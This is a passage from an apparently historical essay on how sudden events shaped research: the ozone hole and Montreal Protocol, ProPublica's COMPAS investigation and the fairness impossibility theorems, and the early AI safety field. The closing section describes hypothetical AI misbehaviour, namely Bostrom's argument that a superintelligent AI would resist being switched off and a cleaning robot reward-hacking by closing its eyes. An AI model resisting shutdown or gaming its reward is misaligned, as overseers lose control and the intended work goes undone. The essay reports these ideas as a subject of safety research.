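NASA's team first suspected a faulty instrument. After ruling that out, they looked for ground readings and found some from the American station at the South Pole, which they had always trusted. These were normal, at around 300 units, and nearly twice the satellite's figures. The station's operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, but the station's group did not report the error until 1986. The Halley readings would have resolved the discrepancy, but the British had not sent them to the international archive. NASA's team had to wait for the South Pole readings of October 1984, which agreed with the satellite's. In December the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the following August, and the British group sent its paper to *Nature*.

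The two groups could have made contact earlier. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's centre at Wallops Island to ask whether satellites could confirm the low readings at Halley. But Wallops worked with balloons and rockets, and another centre ran the satellite instruments. A manager passed the letter to a colleague there at Wallops, and there is no record that it went any further.

Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, and Farman remembered things differently. A reader's comment under the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt's post *What did NASA know?* (2017) quotes an interview in which Farman complained that nobody at NASA had been looking at the flagged data and said that the agency knew of the British findings from about January 1985. But the abstract dates from December 1984, and Farman agreed that NASA had deleted nothing.

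UKRI, which funds British research, cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the 1987 treaty would have come five to ten years later if Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin had not found the hole when they did. This is hard to believe, since NASA was due to show its own map three months after their paper appeared. Shigeru Chubachi had also reported unusually low ozone over Japan's Syowa station at a conference in 1984, but few people noticed. Schmidt concludes that one of the other groups would soon have reported the hole, with similar effects on the negotiations. The British paper probably brought the news forward by months.

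After the Prague conference, NASA's map was shown at a meeting in Salzburg. Rowland borrowed a copy and gave it to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 7 November 1985 and used the word "hole" in public for the first time. The public heard the news almost six months after readers of *Nature*, so the discovery did not meet Birkland's requirement that policymakers and the public learn of an event together.

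### The hole and the text of 1987

Negotiations began in late 1986 and produced the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Montreal Protocol* lists 24 countries and the European Economic Community as the first signatories. The protocol froze the production and consumption of the main CFCs and scheduled cuts to half their 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. UKRI says the British research "led directly" to this agreement, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says the discovery "spurred on" negotiators. Several people who took part in the events or studied them closely disagree.

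Benedick's account conflicts most with the usual story. He testified that, during the talks, most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly that did not fit the models and might have natural causes. The case for controls rested on the theory of slow global ozone loss, and Benedick presents the treaty as preventive action rather than a response to past events. Solomon recalls that policymakers reacted coolly to the paper at first, and thinks they did not want to disrupt delicate diplomacy before the science was clear.

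The dates support their view of the treaty's scientific basis. Research aircraft were still flying over Antarctica when the delegates signed, and the first results came out about two weeks later. In *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, Parson (2003) follows two alarming claims made in 1985, one of ozone loss over Antarctica and one of a large loss worldwide, and writes that they were first resolved in the year after the Protocol. UNEP's summary for the treaty's 1990 review lists the cause of the hole among four major findings made since the signing.

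Still, delegates can be influenced by a finding they set aside in the formal discussion. Everybody at the talks knew about the hole, and the McMurdo measurements had already pointed to chlorine. Benedick calls the hole alarming even while explaining that it did not count. As a chief negotiator, he also has some reason to remember the treaty as the product of foresight and good diplomacy. The NASA scientists are not entirely consistent either. Bhartia and McPeters write that the hole "arguably" did not directly influence the signing, but Kuthunur quotes Bhartia as saying in 2012 that policymakers who saw the picture needed little persuasion.

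Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, suggests how the hole could have influenced policy without scientific proof. People had pictured the ozone layer as a fabric slowly wearing thin, and a hole was more urgent and quite unexpected. Grundmann argues that the official assessments gave governments a justification for controls, but that public concern, stirred up by campaigning scientists and their allies, did more to bring the controls about. In the weeks before the signing, the *New York Times* ran eight articles on the subject and the German press ran two. The United States was pressing for cuts at the time, while the European Community was resisting them. American environmentalists campaigned so effectively in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them.

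This is suggestive, but ten articles are a small sample, and the press may have been following the government rather than leading it. An Austrian negotiator remembered the American delegation courting journalists to raise expectations. The campaign in Britain is better evidence that public pressure was real, though it does not show how much of that pressure the hole caused.

Two political scientists put more weight on experts. Peter Haas argued in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them form policy. Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* also credits a small group of experts, who persuaded governments to look beyond the short term despite having no conventional political or economic power. Their account fits the years from 1977 to 1985 well, when the talks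 moved forward before the hole was reported. It explains less well why a process that had produced no binding limits in eight years produced them in 1987.

Commercial interest may partly explain why American producers reconsidered their opposition to controls from 1986. They had complained that the aerosol ban gave their European rivals an unfair advantage, and Grundmann suggests this as the reason. The ban can explain why they would prefer international rules to further national ones, but it was nine years old by then, so it hardly explains the timing. The timing fits the picture of the hole, which had appeared a few months earlier. It also fits the approach of the negotiations authorised at Vienna, which gave companies a reason to settle their position regardless of the hole. An earlier article, *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* (Grundmann, 1998), rejected explanations that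 rely only on a chemical company's search for profit or only on expert consensus.

The hole seems to have had a limited effect on the 1987 text. Governments had agreed to negotiate before the paper appeared, so the hole cannot explain why they were negotiating. It may have made them willing to accept deeper cuts, but the negotiator best placed to know says it had little influence.

### From a partial cut to a phase-out

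The hole's effect on later events is much clearer. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported on a review of all the earlier measurements. It found that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen slightly but significantly between 1969 and 1986. Benedick says the report also implicated CFCs "beyond dispute" in ozone loss, including the loss over Antarctica. Grundmann reads the report more cautiously, as showing agreement that ozone was declining worldwide but not on why.

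In early March, DuPont's chairman wrote to senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions in CFC emissions. Later that month, within days of the panel's report, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. This timing strongly suggests that the report triggered the decision, particularly given what DuPont had promised in 1975. The ozone hole explains only part of the decision, because the panel had also found ozone losses over the cities where DuPont's customers lived.

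The hole showed how far the cuts had to go, which the northern losses could not have done. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about two without any visible effect on ozone, and then the ozone collapsed. By the late 1980s the concentration was about three parts per billion and still rising. Benedick explains that stabilising it would have made the hole permanent, and that restoring the ozone required a return to two parts per billion or less. Halving production could not achieve this, because CFCs last so long that they would have kept accumulating. The models behind the Protocol had also failed to predict either the hole or the size of the losses elsewhere, so they probably underestimated future losses too.

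Governments could already act on this through the Protocol, which required its members to base later decisions on expert assessments. According to NOAA, the assessments of 1988, 1989, 1991 and 1994 informed its amendments. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window opened when a treaty ready for revision was already in place. The Protocol came into force in January 1989, the London Amendment tightened it in 1990, and the list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90.

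Solomon believes that the 1985 paper led to the Protocol's fast ratification and to the later restrictions. For the restrictions, at least, the timing fits this view, as does Parson's finding that the answers to the two claims of 1985 made calls to eliminate the chemicals more widespread. Much of this happened outside the two years that Birkland allows for a focusing event to take effect. The hole took longer to influence policy because scientists first had to find out what had caused it.

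### What it did for the research

Ozone research was hardly a fringe subject in 1985. The year before, NASA, NOAA and several international bodies had begun an assessment that involved about 150 scientists and filled three volumes. The hole changed the direction of the work. Physical chemists began studying surface chemistry to learn what happens on cloud particles, modellers moved from two-dimensional to three-dimensional models, and new expeditions went to the Arctic. Solomon writes that the paper abruptly transformed the careers of hundreds of scientists. This is a participant's judgement, but the expeditions of 1986 and 1987 show how quickly scientists responded.

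The Morris worm had no comparable effect on academic computer security. A likely reason is that programmers understood how the worm worked within two days, and the remaining work was mostly coordination. Atmospheric chemists, by contrast, faced a large ozone loss that their best models could not reproduce, and they had several theories they could test by going to Antarctica.

The ozone findings did not guarantee funding for further research. Benedick recounts that in 1985 the British government, which then opposed strong controls, stopped paying for the Antarctic research that was detecting ozone losses. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association covered the shortfall. It did not favour controls either, but its members wanted the question settled so that they could plan.

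The sudden event of May 1985 was the publication of a four-page paper. By then, ozone over Halley had been falling every spring since the late 1970s. Because the event was itself a publication, the credit can't be divided between the two. Publication alone was not enough, as Chubachi's report from Syowa shows, and neither was a low reading, since satellites had recorded values of around 200 units over Antarctica as early as 1970. The British team had a record long enough to reveal a trend, and Molina and Rowland had given a reason to suspect the cause.

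## How a news investigation gives researchers data and a problem: COMPAS

On 23 May 2016 ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, in which Angwin, Larson and colleagues investigated the COMPAS risk score. They found that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes about Black and white defendants. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given rating meant the same thing for both groups. Within five months, researchers had shown that both claims could be true, and that for a population like these defendants, no score could meet both the company's standard and ProPublica's.

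As with the ozone hole, the sudden event was a publication. ProPublica put its data online with the story, whereas the British ozone team had not sent its Halley readings to the international archive. Researchers downloaded ProPublica's data to check the finding and kept using it for years to test new methods.

### Twenty years of earlier work

Bias in computer systems was an old subject by 2016. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had sorted it into three kinds in 1996. According to an entry in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, "preexisting" bias comes from society's institutions and habits, "technical" bias from the limits of the technology, and "emergent" bias from the setting in which people use it. The same entry describes an explosion of academic work on the subject in the late 2000s and early 2010s.

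Some of that work was highly theoretical. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed that a fair system must treat similar people similarly. Let d(x, y) be a measure, from 0 to 1, of how different two people are for the purpose at hand, such as repaying a loan. The system may decide partly at random, but its probabilities for x and y must not differ by more than d(x, y). Two equally creditworthy people would then have the same chance of seeing a particular credit card offer. The hard part is deciding how similar two people are, which Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to do. They also showed that a simpler standard, statistical parity, which requires equal outcomes for groups, can allow blatant unfairness to individuals.

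Their opening example came from a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* report that a credit card company used a tracking network to decide which cards to show new visitors to its website. One of the two reporters was Julia Angwin, who six years later was the lead author of *Machine Bias*. Journalists were therefore giving researchers in this field problems to study well before COMPAS.

Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in Montreal on 12 December 2014. Their announcement quoted a White House report from earlier that year, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate without anyone intending it and had asked for more technical expertise to prevent this. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil attended, and in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency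 in big data models* (2014), a post on the blog mathbabe, she was delighted that the workshop had happened at all. She had left a job in 2011 to study these questions and had not known of anyone else thinking about them. Dwork's group was finishing its paper also in 2011, so the few people working on the subject may not have known about one another.

Criminologists had already found the same disparity that ProPublica would report, but their work had little effect. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre, of the Salvation Army's correctional services, studied 532 men in a work-release programme who had been assessed with a rival risk score. The score wrongly classed 42.7 per cent of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7 per cent of white men. Whiteacre urged other institutions to run the same simple check on their own scores. Seven years later, the researchers Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed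 19 American risk tools and found no substantial set of studies on whether the scores were racially biased; Desmarais told ProPublica that "the data do not exist".

In 2014 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, warned that risk scores might be adding to racial disparities and asked the federal sentencing commission to study them, but the commission did not launch a study. By early 2016, a small community of computer scientists was looking for concrete cases of unfair algorithms. Risk scores were widely used, and almost nobody outside the industry had tested them for bias.

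### What ProPublica measured

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its developer, Northpointe, calculated scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. One asked whether a parent had ever been in jail, and another how many of the defendant's friends were taking drugs illegally. None asked about race. The company kept the exact calculation secret. Each defendant received a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 meant low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

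Broward County, Florida, which includes Fort Lauderdale, had used COMPAS since 2008 to help judges decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica chose it because it was large and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office supplied the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The methods article that accompanied the story, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, sets out what the reporters did next:

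1. They kept the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial.
2. They matched these people to about 80,000 criminal records by name and date of birth. A random check of 400 cases found errors in 3.75 per cent.
3. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, the period that Northpointe's own guide gives for the score. They left out traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances and arrests for missing a court date.
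4. They treated medium and high scores alike as "higher risk", because Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies pay more attention to both.

The main comparison covered 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
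| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated higher-risk. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have been rated low-risk. The reporters also fitted a statistical model that controlled for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, and reported that Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score.

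Critics questioned ProPublica's decision to count medium scores as high risk, since a medium score arguably doesn't label someone a likely reoffender. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the disparity grew, and Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe rejected the analysis, and its researchers published a technical response. They used a different test, called predictive parity, as the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). A score passes this test if the people it rates as high risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Anthony Flores and two colleagues defended COMPAS using a closely related test, calibration, which requires each score from 1 to 10 to correspond to the same chance of reoffending regardless of race. COMPAS came close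 to passing both tests. In ProPublica's own figures, among defendants with a higher-risk rating, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants went on to reoffend.

ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same mistakes by different totals. COMPAS wrongly rated 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants as higher risk. ProPublica divided these numbers by everyone in each group who did not reoffend (1,795 and 1,488), which gives 45 and 23 per cent. Northpointe's test divides them by everyone in each group with a higher-risk rating (2,174 and 854), which gives 37 and 41 per cent. On that measure, the rating was wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

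Each measure gives somebody in a courtroom information they have good reason to want. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how often such scores are right. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) add in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if the same score meant different risks for Black and white defendants, judges would have an incentive to treat people with equal scores differently by race.

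A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the chance of being rated high-risk anyway. Chouldechova calculated how a difference in that chance between two groups would affect sentences under a simple policy that gives everyone rated high-risk a longer sentence. Among people who would not have reoffended, the groups' average sentences would differ by the extra time multiplied by the difference in their chances of being rated high-risk. If a high-risk rating added a year, the Broward figures imply that the average Black defendant who would not have reoffended would get a sentence about two and a half months longer than the average white one.

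### Why a score could not pass both tests

Chouldechova showed that the conflict follows from simple arithmetic. It involves four quantities, which one can calculate separately for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score rates as high risk.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the score rates as low risk.
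- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend.

Take a group of N people. The number who reoffend is pN, and the score catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them. These true positives make up a fraction PPV of everyone rated high risk, so for each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. The number of false positives is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the number of non-reoffenders, (1 − p)N, gives Chouldechova's relation:

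FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and a score has a PPV of 70 per cent and an FNR of 30 per cent in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
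| Reoffenders rated high risk | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly rated high risk | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

A person in group A who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be rated high risk as one in group B, although the rating is equally reliable in both groups and the score misses the same share of reoffenders. Lowering the threshold for group B until 210 non-reoffenders were rated high risk would equalise the false positive rates. If this caught no more reoffenders, only half of the people rated high risk in group B would reoffend, compared with 70 per cent in group A. Rating far fewer people in group A high risk could also equalise the rates without changing the PPV, but the score would then miss 70 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 30.

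The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found came from the difference in base rates. For all defendants together, the PPV was 61 per cent and the FNR 37 per cent. Applying those values to both groups, with actual base rates of 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, produces false positive rates of about 42 and 26 per cent. The observed rates were 45 and 23 per cent, so on this calculation the base rates account for about three-quarters of the gap. This does not prove that the gap is fair, because the base rates are based on arrests rather than crimes.

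Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result about scores that express a probability, without any cut-off between high and low risk. They considered three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, 60 per cent of the people who score 0.6 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the negative class means that people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the positive class requires the same for people who do reoffend. ProPublica's complaint was essentially that COMPAS violated the two balance conditions, and the replies showed that it satisfied calibration.

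A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups have the same base rate. The core of the argument is short. If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group must equal the group's base rate, p. Write x for the average score of non-reoffenders and y for that of reoffenders. Then:

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. If the base rate p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, so that every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If p is the same, other solutions exist, but the simplest is useless to a court because it gives everybody the same score.

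Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to any method of assigning risk, including a judge's unaided estimate, so abolishing the software would not remove the conflict.

### Why researchers took it up

The quick response is good evidence that the story changed what some researchers worked on. Kleinberg and colleagues released their paper in September 2016, and its abstract begins with "recent discussion in the public sphere" about algorithms and fairness. In October, Chouldechova circulated the first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), which she built around ProPublica's findings. A third group, led by Sam Corbett-Davies, independently reached the same conclusion as Chouldechova. These researchers named the public dispute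 as their subject while it was going on, well within Birkland's two years.

The mathematics required no new technique, and researchers could have derived Chouldechova's relation decades earlier. Calibration was already a standard check for bias in educational and psychological testing. The dispute gave researchers a reason to compare the two standards. A company and a newsroom had each published a plausible definition of fairness and reached opposite verdicts on the same people, seemingly without noticing that the definitions conflicted. This gave theorists an important and unusually well-posed problem that they could solve in a summer.

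The story was also easy to retell. It opened with Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman who, with a friend, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter in the street and dropped them when the child's mother shouted. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery, had stolen $86.35 worth of tools from a shop. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. One pair of cases proves nothing about 7,000 people, but it gave readers a concrete example of what the statistics described. O'Neil wrote the next day, in *ProPublica report* (2016), that the article explained "in human terms" what a biased algorithm looks like. O'Neil's book about these models, *Weapons of Math Destruction*, was already due to come out, so O'Neil had a message ready when the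 subject began to draw attention.

The dataset probably had the longest-lasting effect. Before ProPublica's records request, computer scientists studying risk scores would have had to obtain court records and match them by hand. Afterwards they could get the data in minutes and start at once, as others later did with newly released AI models. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) examined 558 articles on fairness from seven major conferences and a series of workshops between 2014 and mid-2021, and found that 81, or about one in seven, used the COMPAS data. Only Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census survey, was more common, with 118 articles. The third most common, a set of German credit records from the 1970s, had 35. COMPAS reached second place in five years, while Adult had been available since 1996.

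In 2014, the FAT/ML workshop was a one-day event in a single room. By 2018, the field had its own conference, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency. Its proceedings, published by PMLR, include papers on subjects far from criminal justice, such as gender stereotypes in Bollywood films and the automated analysis of social media posts.

It is harder to say how much of this growth the story caused. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Matias Barenstein (2019) describes the story as a notable event that helped propel the research, which seems fair. The total of 558 articles runs from 2014, so we can't use it to measure how much faster people were publishing after May 2016. The workshop and the White House report came before the story, and companies were using machine learning for more and more decisions at the time. Adult's popularity also suggests that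 many researchers would have written papers on fairness without COMPAS, since they needed only a table with a column for race or sex. The field would almost certainly have grown anyway, perhaps somewhat later.

The story's influence on the content of the research is easier to see. Dwork's group had worked on similarity between individuals, and in early 2017 Chouldechova still wrote that statistical parity was probably the criterion most readers knew best. The argument over COMPAS made error rates and calibration central to the research. It was not the only influence, since Hardt and two co-authors proposed closely related criteria based on error rates the same year the story appeared, using credit scores as their example. But the theorems about incompatible criteria became a line of research in their own right, which continues in *The Pokémon Theorem: Fairness Criteria Can't Catch 'Em All*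 (2026).

Whiteacre's study found a similar disparity by the same method ten years before ProPublica did, but nothing comparable followed. Its sample was smaller, it got much less publicity, and it appeared before there was a community of computer scientists who wanted to work on such a problem. ProPublica's finding reached people who already had the tools to study it.

### A convenient dataset with serious faults

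It took three years for anyone to report the most important mistake in the data. Barenstein, a staff economist at the Federal Trade Commission working independently, plotted the defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if they had been assessed by 1 April 2014. The reporters applied this cutoff to people who had not reoffended but kept everyone who had, including those assessed as late as December 2014.

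The file therefore contained 40 per cent more reoffenders than it should have, an excess of 998 people. Barenstein's correction lowered the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 per cent to 36.2 per cent. The mistake also distorted the PPV, on which Northpointe had based its defence. It barely affected ProPublica's main finding, because the false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate changed little. The theorems still held too, since they require only that base rates differ. But by 2019 many researchers had tested their methods on the faulty file, apparently without examining it closely.

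The dataset has more serious problems than a wrong filter. Fabris and colleagues list clerical errors from joining several sources, redundant variables, and the absence of several risk factors that COMPAS uses. The file also contains names alongside race and criminal history, so identifying the defendants is trivial. Because there is no agreed way to clean the data, two papers that report results "on COMPAS" may not be comparable.

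The main problem is that the data record arrests, while researchers usually want to know about crimes. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a Black person who reoffends is more likely to be recorded as doing so than a white person who reoffends. Past arrests, which many models use to make predictions, have the same fault. In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Bao, Zhou and colleagues quote a former New Orleans public defender who said that three arrests showed only that a Black man had been living in the city, but were a bad sign in a white man. A method that equalises error rates in such data may therefore not make the treatment of people any fairer.

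For these reasons, Bao and colleagues argue that COMPAS is a poor benchmark, or shared test for comparing methods. They warn computer scientists that a paper presented as purely technical may still imply something about how courts ought to work. One co-author, Sarah Desmarais, had told ProPublica five years earlier that data on racial bias in risk scores did not exist.

The warnings did not stop researchers from using COMPAS, because anyone who improves on an earlier method has to test the new one on the same data. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), for example, acknowledges the concerns of Bao and colleagues but still reports results on COMPAS, as a technical comparison with Kleinberg's. Fabris and colleagues describe the same incentive across the field, where each new paper makes the benchmark more established.

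Some of the unfairness that researchers have reported in models trained on these data may result from their method. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes experiments that trained many models on COMPAS and combined their predictions, whereas most papers select a few individual models. The individual models had radically different error rates for the two groups, but in the combined predictions the gap in false positive rates was only 1.8 to 3 per cent, far smaller than much of the literature reports. This suggests that papers comparing a handful of models were partly measuring chance. The result concerns the researchers' own models and does not affect ProPublica's finding about Northpointe's score. It also does not contradict the theorem, since a score with nearly equal false positive rates can still differ between groups in its PPV or its false negative rate.

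### Whether the courts changed

Courts had used COMPAS in very different ways before the story. In Wisconsin in 2013, Paul Zilly faced a year in county jail under a plea deal for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The judge saw his high COMPAS score for violent crime, rejected the deal, and sentenced him to two years in prison. Tim Brennan, who had helped design COMPAS, then testified that he had not meant it for sentencing. The judge reduced the term to 18 months, saying he would probably have given that without the score. In Broward County, the judge who handled most pretrial hearings told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

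The clearest judicial response came in July 2016, from Wisconsin's supreme court. Eric Loomis had challenged his sentence because the judge had cited his COMPAS score, and the court had heard arguments a month before the story appeared. It ruled that judges could keep using the scores, provided that a score did not determine the sentence. It also required the reports that judges receive to include written warnings, among them that studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk. The story may well have contributed to that warning.

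Legislators also kept adopting risk scores. When *Machine Bias* came out, a bill before Congress would have required risk assessments in federal prisons. It failed, but the First Step Act of 2018 introduced the requirement. Bao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that agencies across the country were using such tools for bail, sentencing, probation and parole. Researchers had shifted their focus within months of the investigation, while courts had mostly kept using the scores with added cautions.

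This is partly because a researcher can take up a new problem alone, while risk scores were built into thousands of local arrangements. Broward County had bought COMPAS, for about $22,000 a year, to relieve its overcrowded jails without building another. The dispute over false positive rates did not reduce the overcrowding. The research also gave courts little to adopt. Kleinberg and colleagues said they were not recommending how to resolve the conflict between definitions of fairness. In Kingdon's terms, the story exposed a problem, but the specialists mainly showed that no technical solution would satisfy everyone.

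Even a score that all sides accepted as fair might have changed little, because people decide how to use it. Bao and colleagues report that many judges ignore the recommendations, and that they may depart from them more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Local officials also have discretion. When Cook County, Illinois, adopted another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in 2015, defendants with the highest score were recommended for detention, although the tool's guidelines rule out that use. As late as 2021, there was little conclusive research on how risk scores affect incarceration or racial disparities in the long run, so a court that dropped the scores in response to ProPublica could not have known whether its decisions would become fairer.

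## What AI safety had achieved through research before ChatGPT

Between 2014 and 2022, AI safety went from a subject that prominent AI researchers joked about to one with grants, workshops and teams at leading laboratories. A small group of philosophers, donors and computer scientists wrote a book, held a conference, gave out money and published papers, and one of the methods they developed was used in ChatGPT. No accident or exposé comparable to *Machine Bias* started the field's growth.

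### A worry from outside the profession

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, asked a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel doubted there would be a large-scale loss of control or an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The panellists suggested explaining to the public why scientists were not worried. They met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975, but Horvitz and Selman stressed that the biologists had faced urgent decisions, while AI researchers were openly disappointed by their own progress. Despite its doubts about the catastrophic scenarios, the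 panel saw value in research on verifying how complex systems behave.

In early 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared preventing AI from turning evil to combating overpopulation on Mars, in an interview that appears in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. He repeated the comparison that December at a symposium during the NeurIPS conference, replacing Mars with Alpha Centauri, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, whose members helped to organise the event. Fortune (2016) reported that he used the Mars version again on 9 March 2016, and that he said he did not mind people starting committees on the subject but did not want to be on one.

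### A book, a conference and a letter

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could be dangerous even if its goal sounded harmless. Almost any goal would give it a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off, and a goal its designers had stated slightly wrong could lead to disaster. The book made this argument widely known but gave machine learning researchers little to test.

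In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought Bostrom and other worried outsiders together with AI researchers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that was hard to dismiss as alarmist, since it included Horvitz and Selman, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The organisers kept journalists out, and nobody could share a talk without the speaker's permission. The speakers at a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction were Bostrom, Selman, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had helped to pay for the meeting. In his slides for that session, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had found the warnings "too alarmist", and said that a good fraction of AI researchers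 had since changed their view.

An open letter followed within days. By 11 January, its signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known figures in deep learning, were among the first to sign.

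The letter's mild wording probably helped it attract signatures. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid "potential pitfalls", without mentioning superintelligence or extinction. A sceptic could sign it without accepting Bostrom's argument, and LeCun signed it despite having long dismissed such fears. The signatures are weak evidence that researchers believed in the danger, but they suggest that supporting safety research was no longer embarrassing.

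After the conference, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It described the institute's competition as the first to offer grants explicitly for mainstream academic work on AI safety. The institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced one award of about £1 million to institutes at the two universities.

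When Open Philanthropy reviewed the projects after eighteen months, grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The reviewers believed that the competition had increased the field's "perceived legitimacy", but were unsure by how much. They had also become more worried that some researchers were calling their work safety research when they would have done it anyway. Many of the projects were small, with an average budget of about $60,000 a year, less than the reviewers would have expected one graduate student to cost. There was some sign of influence beyond the grantees. Partly because of the open letter, an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, who argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

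### From wireheading to reward hacking

In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley gave their colleagues something to test. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined their subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They thought that discussing extreme scenarios about superintelligence was unnecessary and could encourage imprecise speculation. Instead they described five problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

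- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: people cannot check every decision, such as whether a stray object is rubbish or somebody's phone.
- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
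- Distributional shift: cleaning materials that work well on a factory floor do harm in an office.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) listed five research problems together. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable technical literature, while side effects and reward hacking had much less. The shared list presented the unfamiliar problems as ordinary open problems in machine learning.

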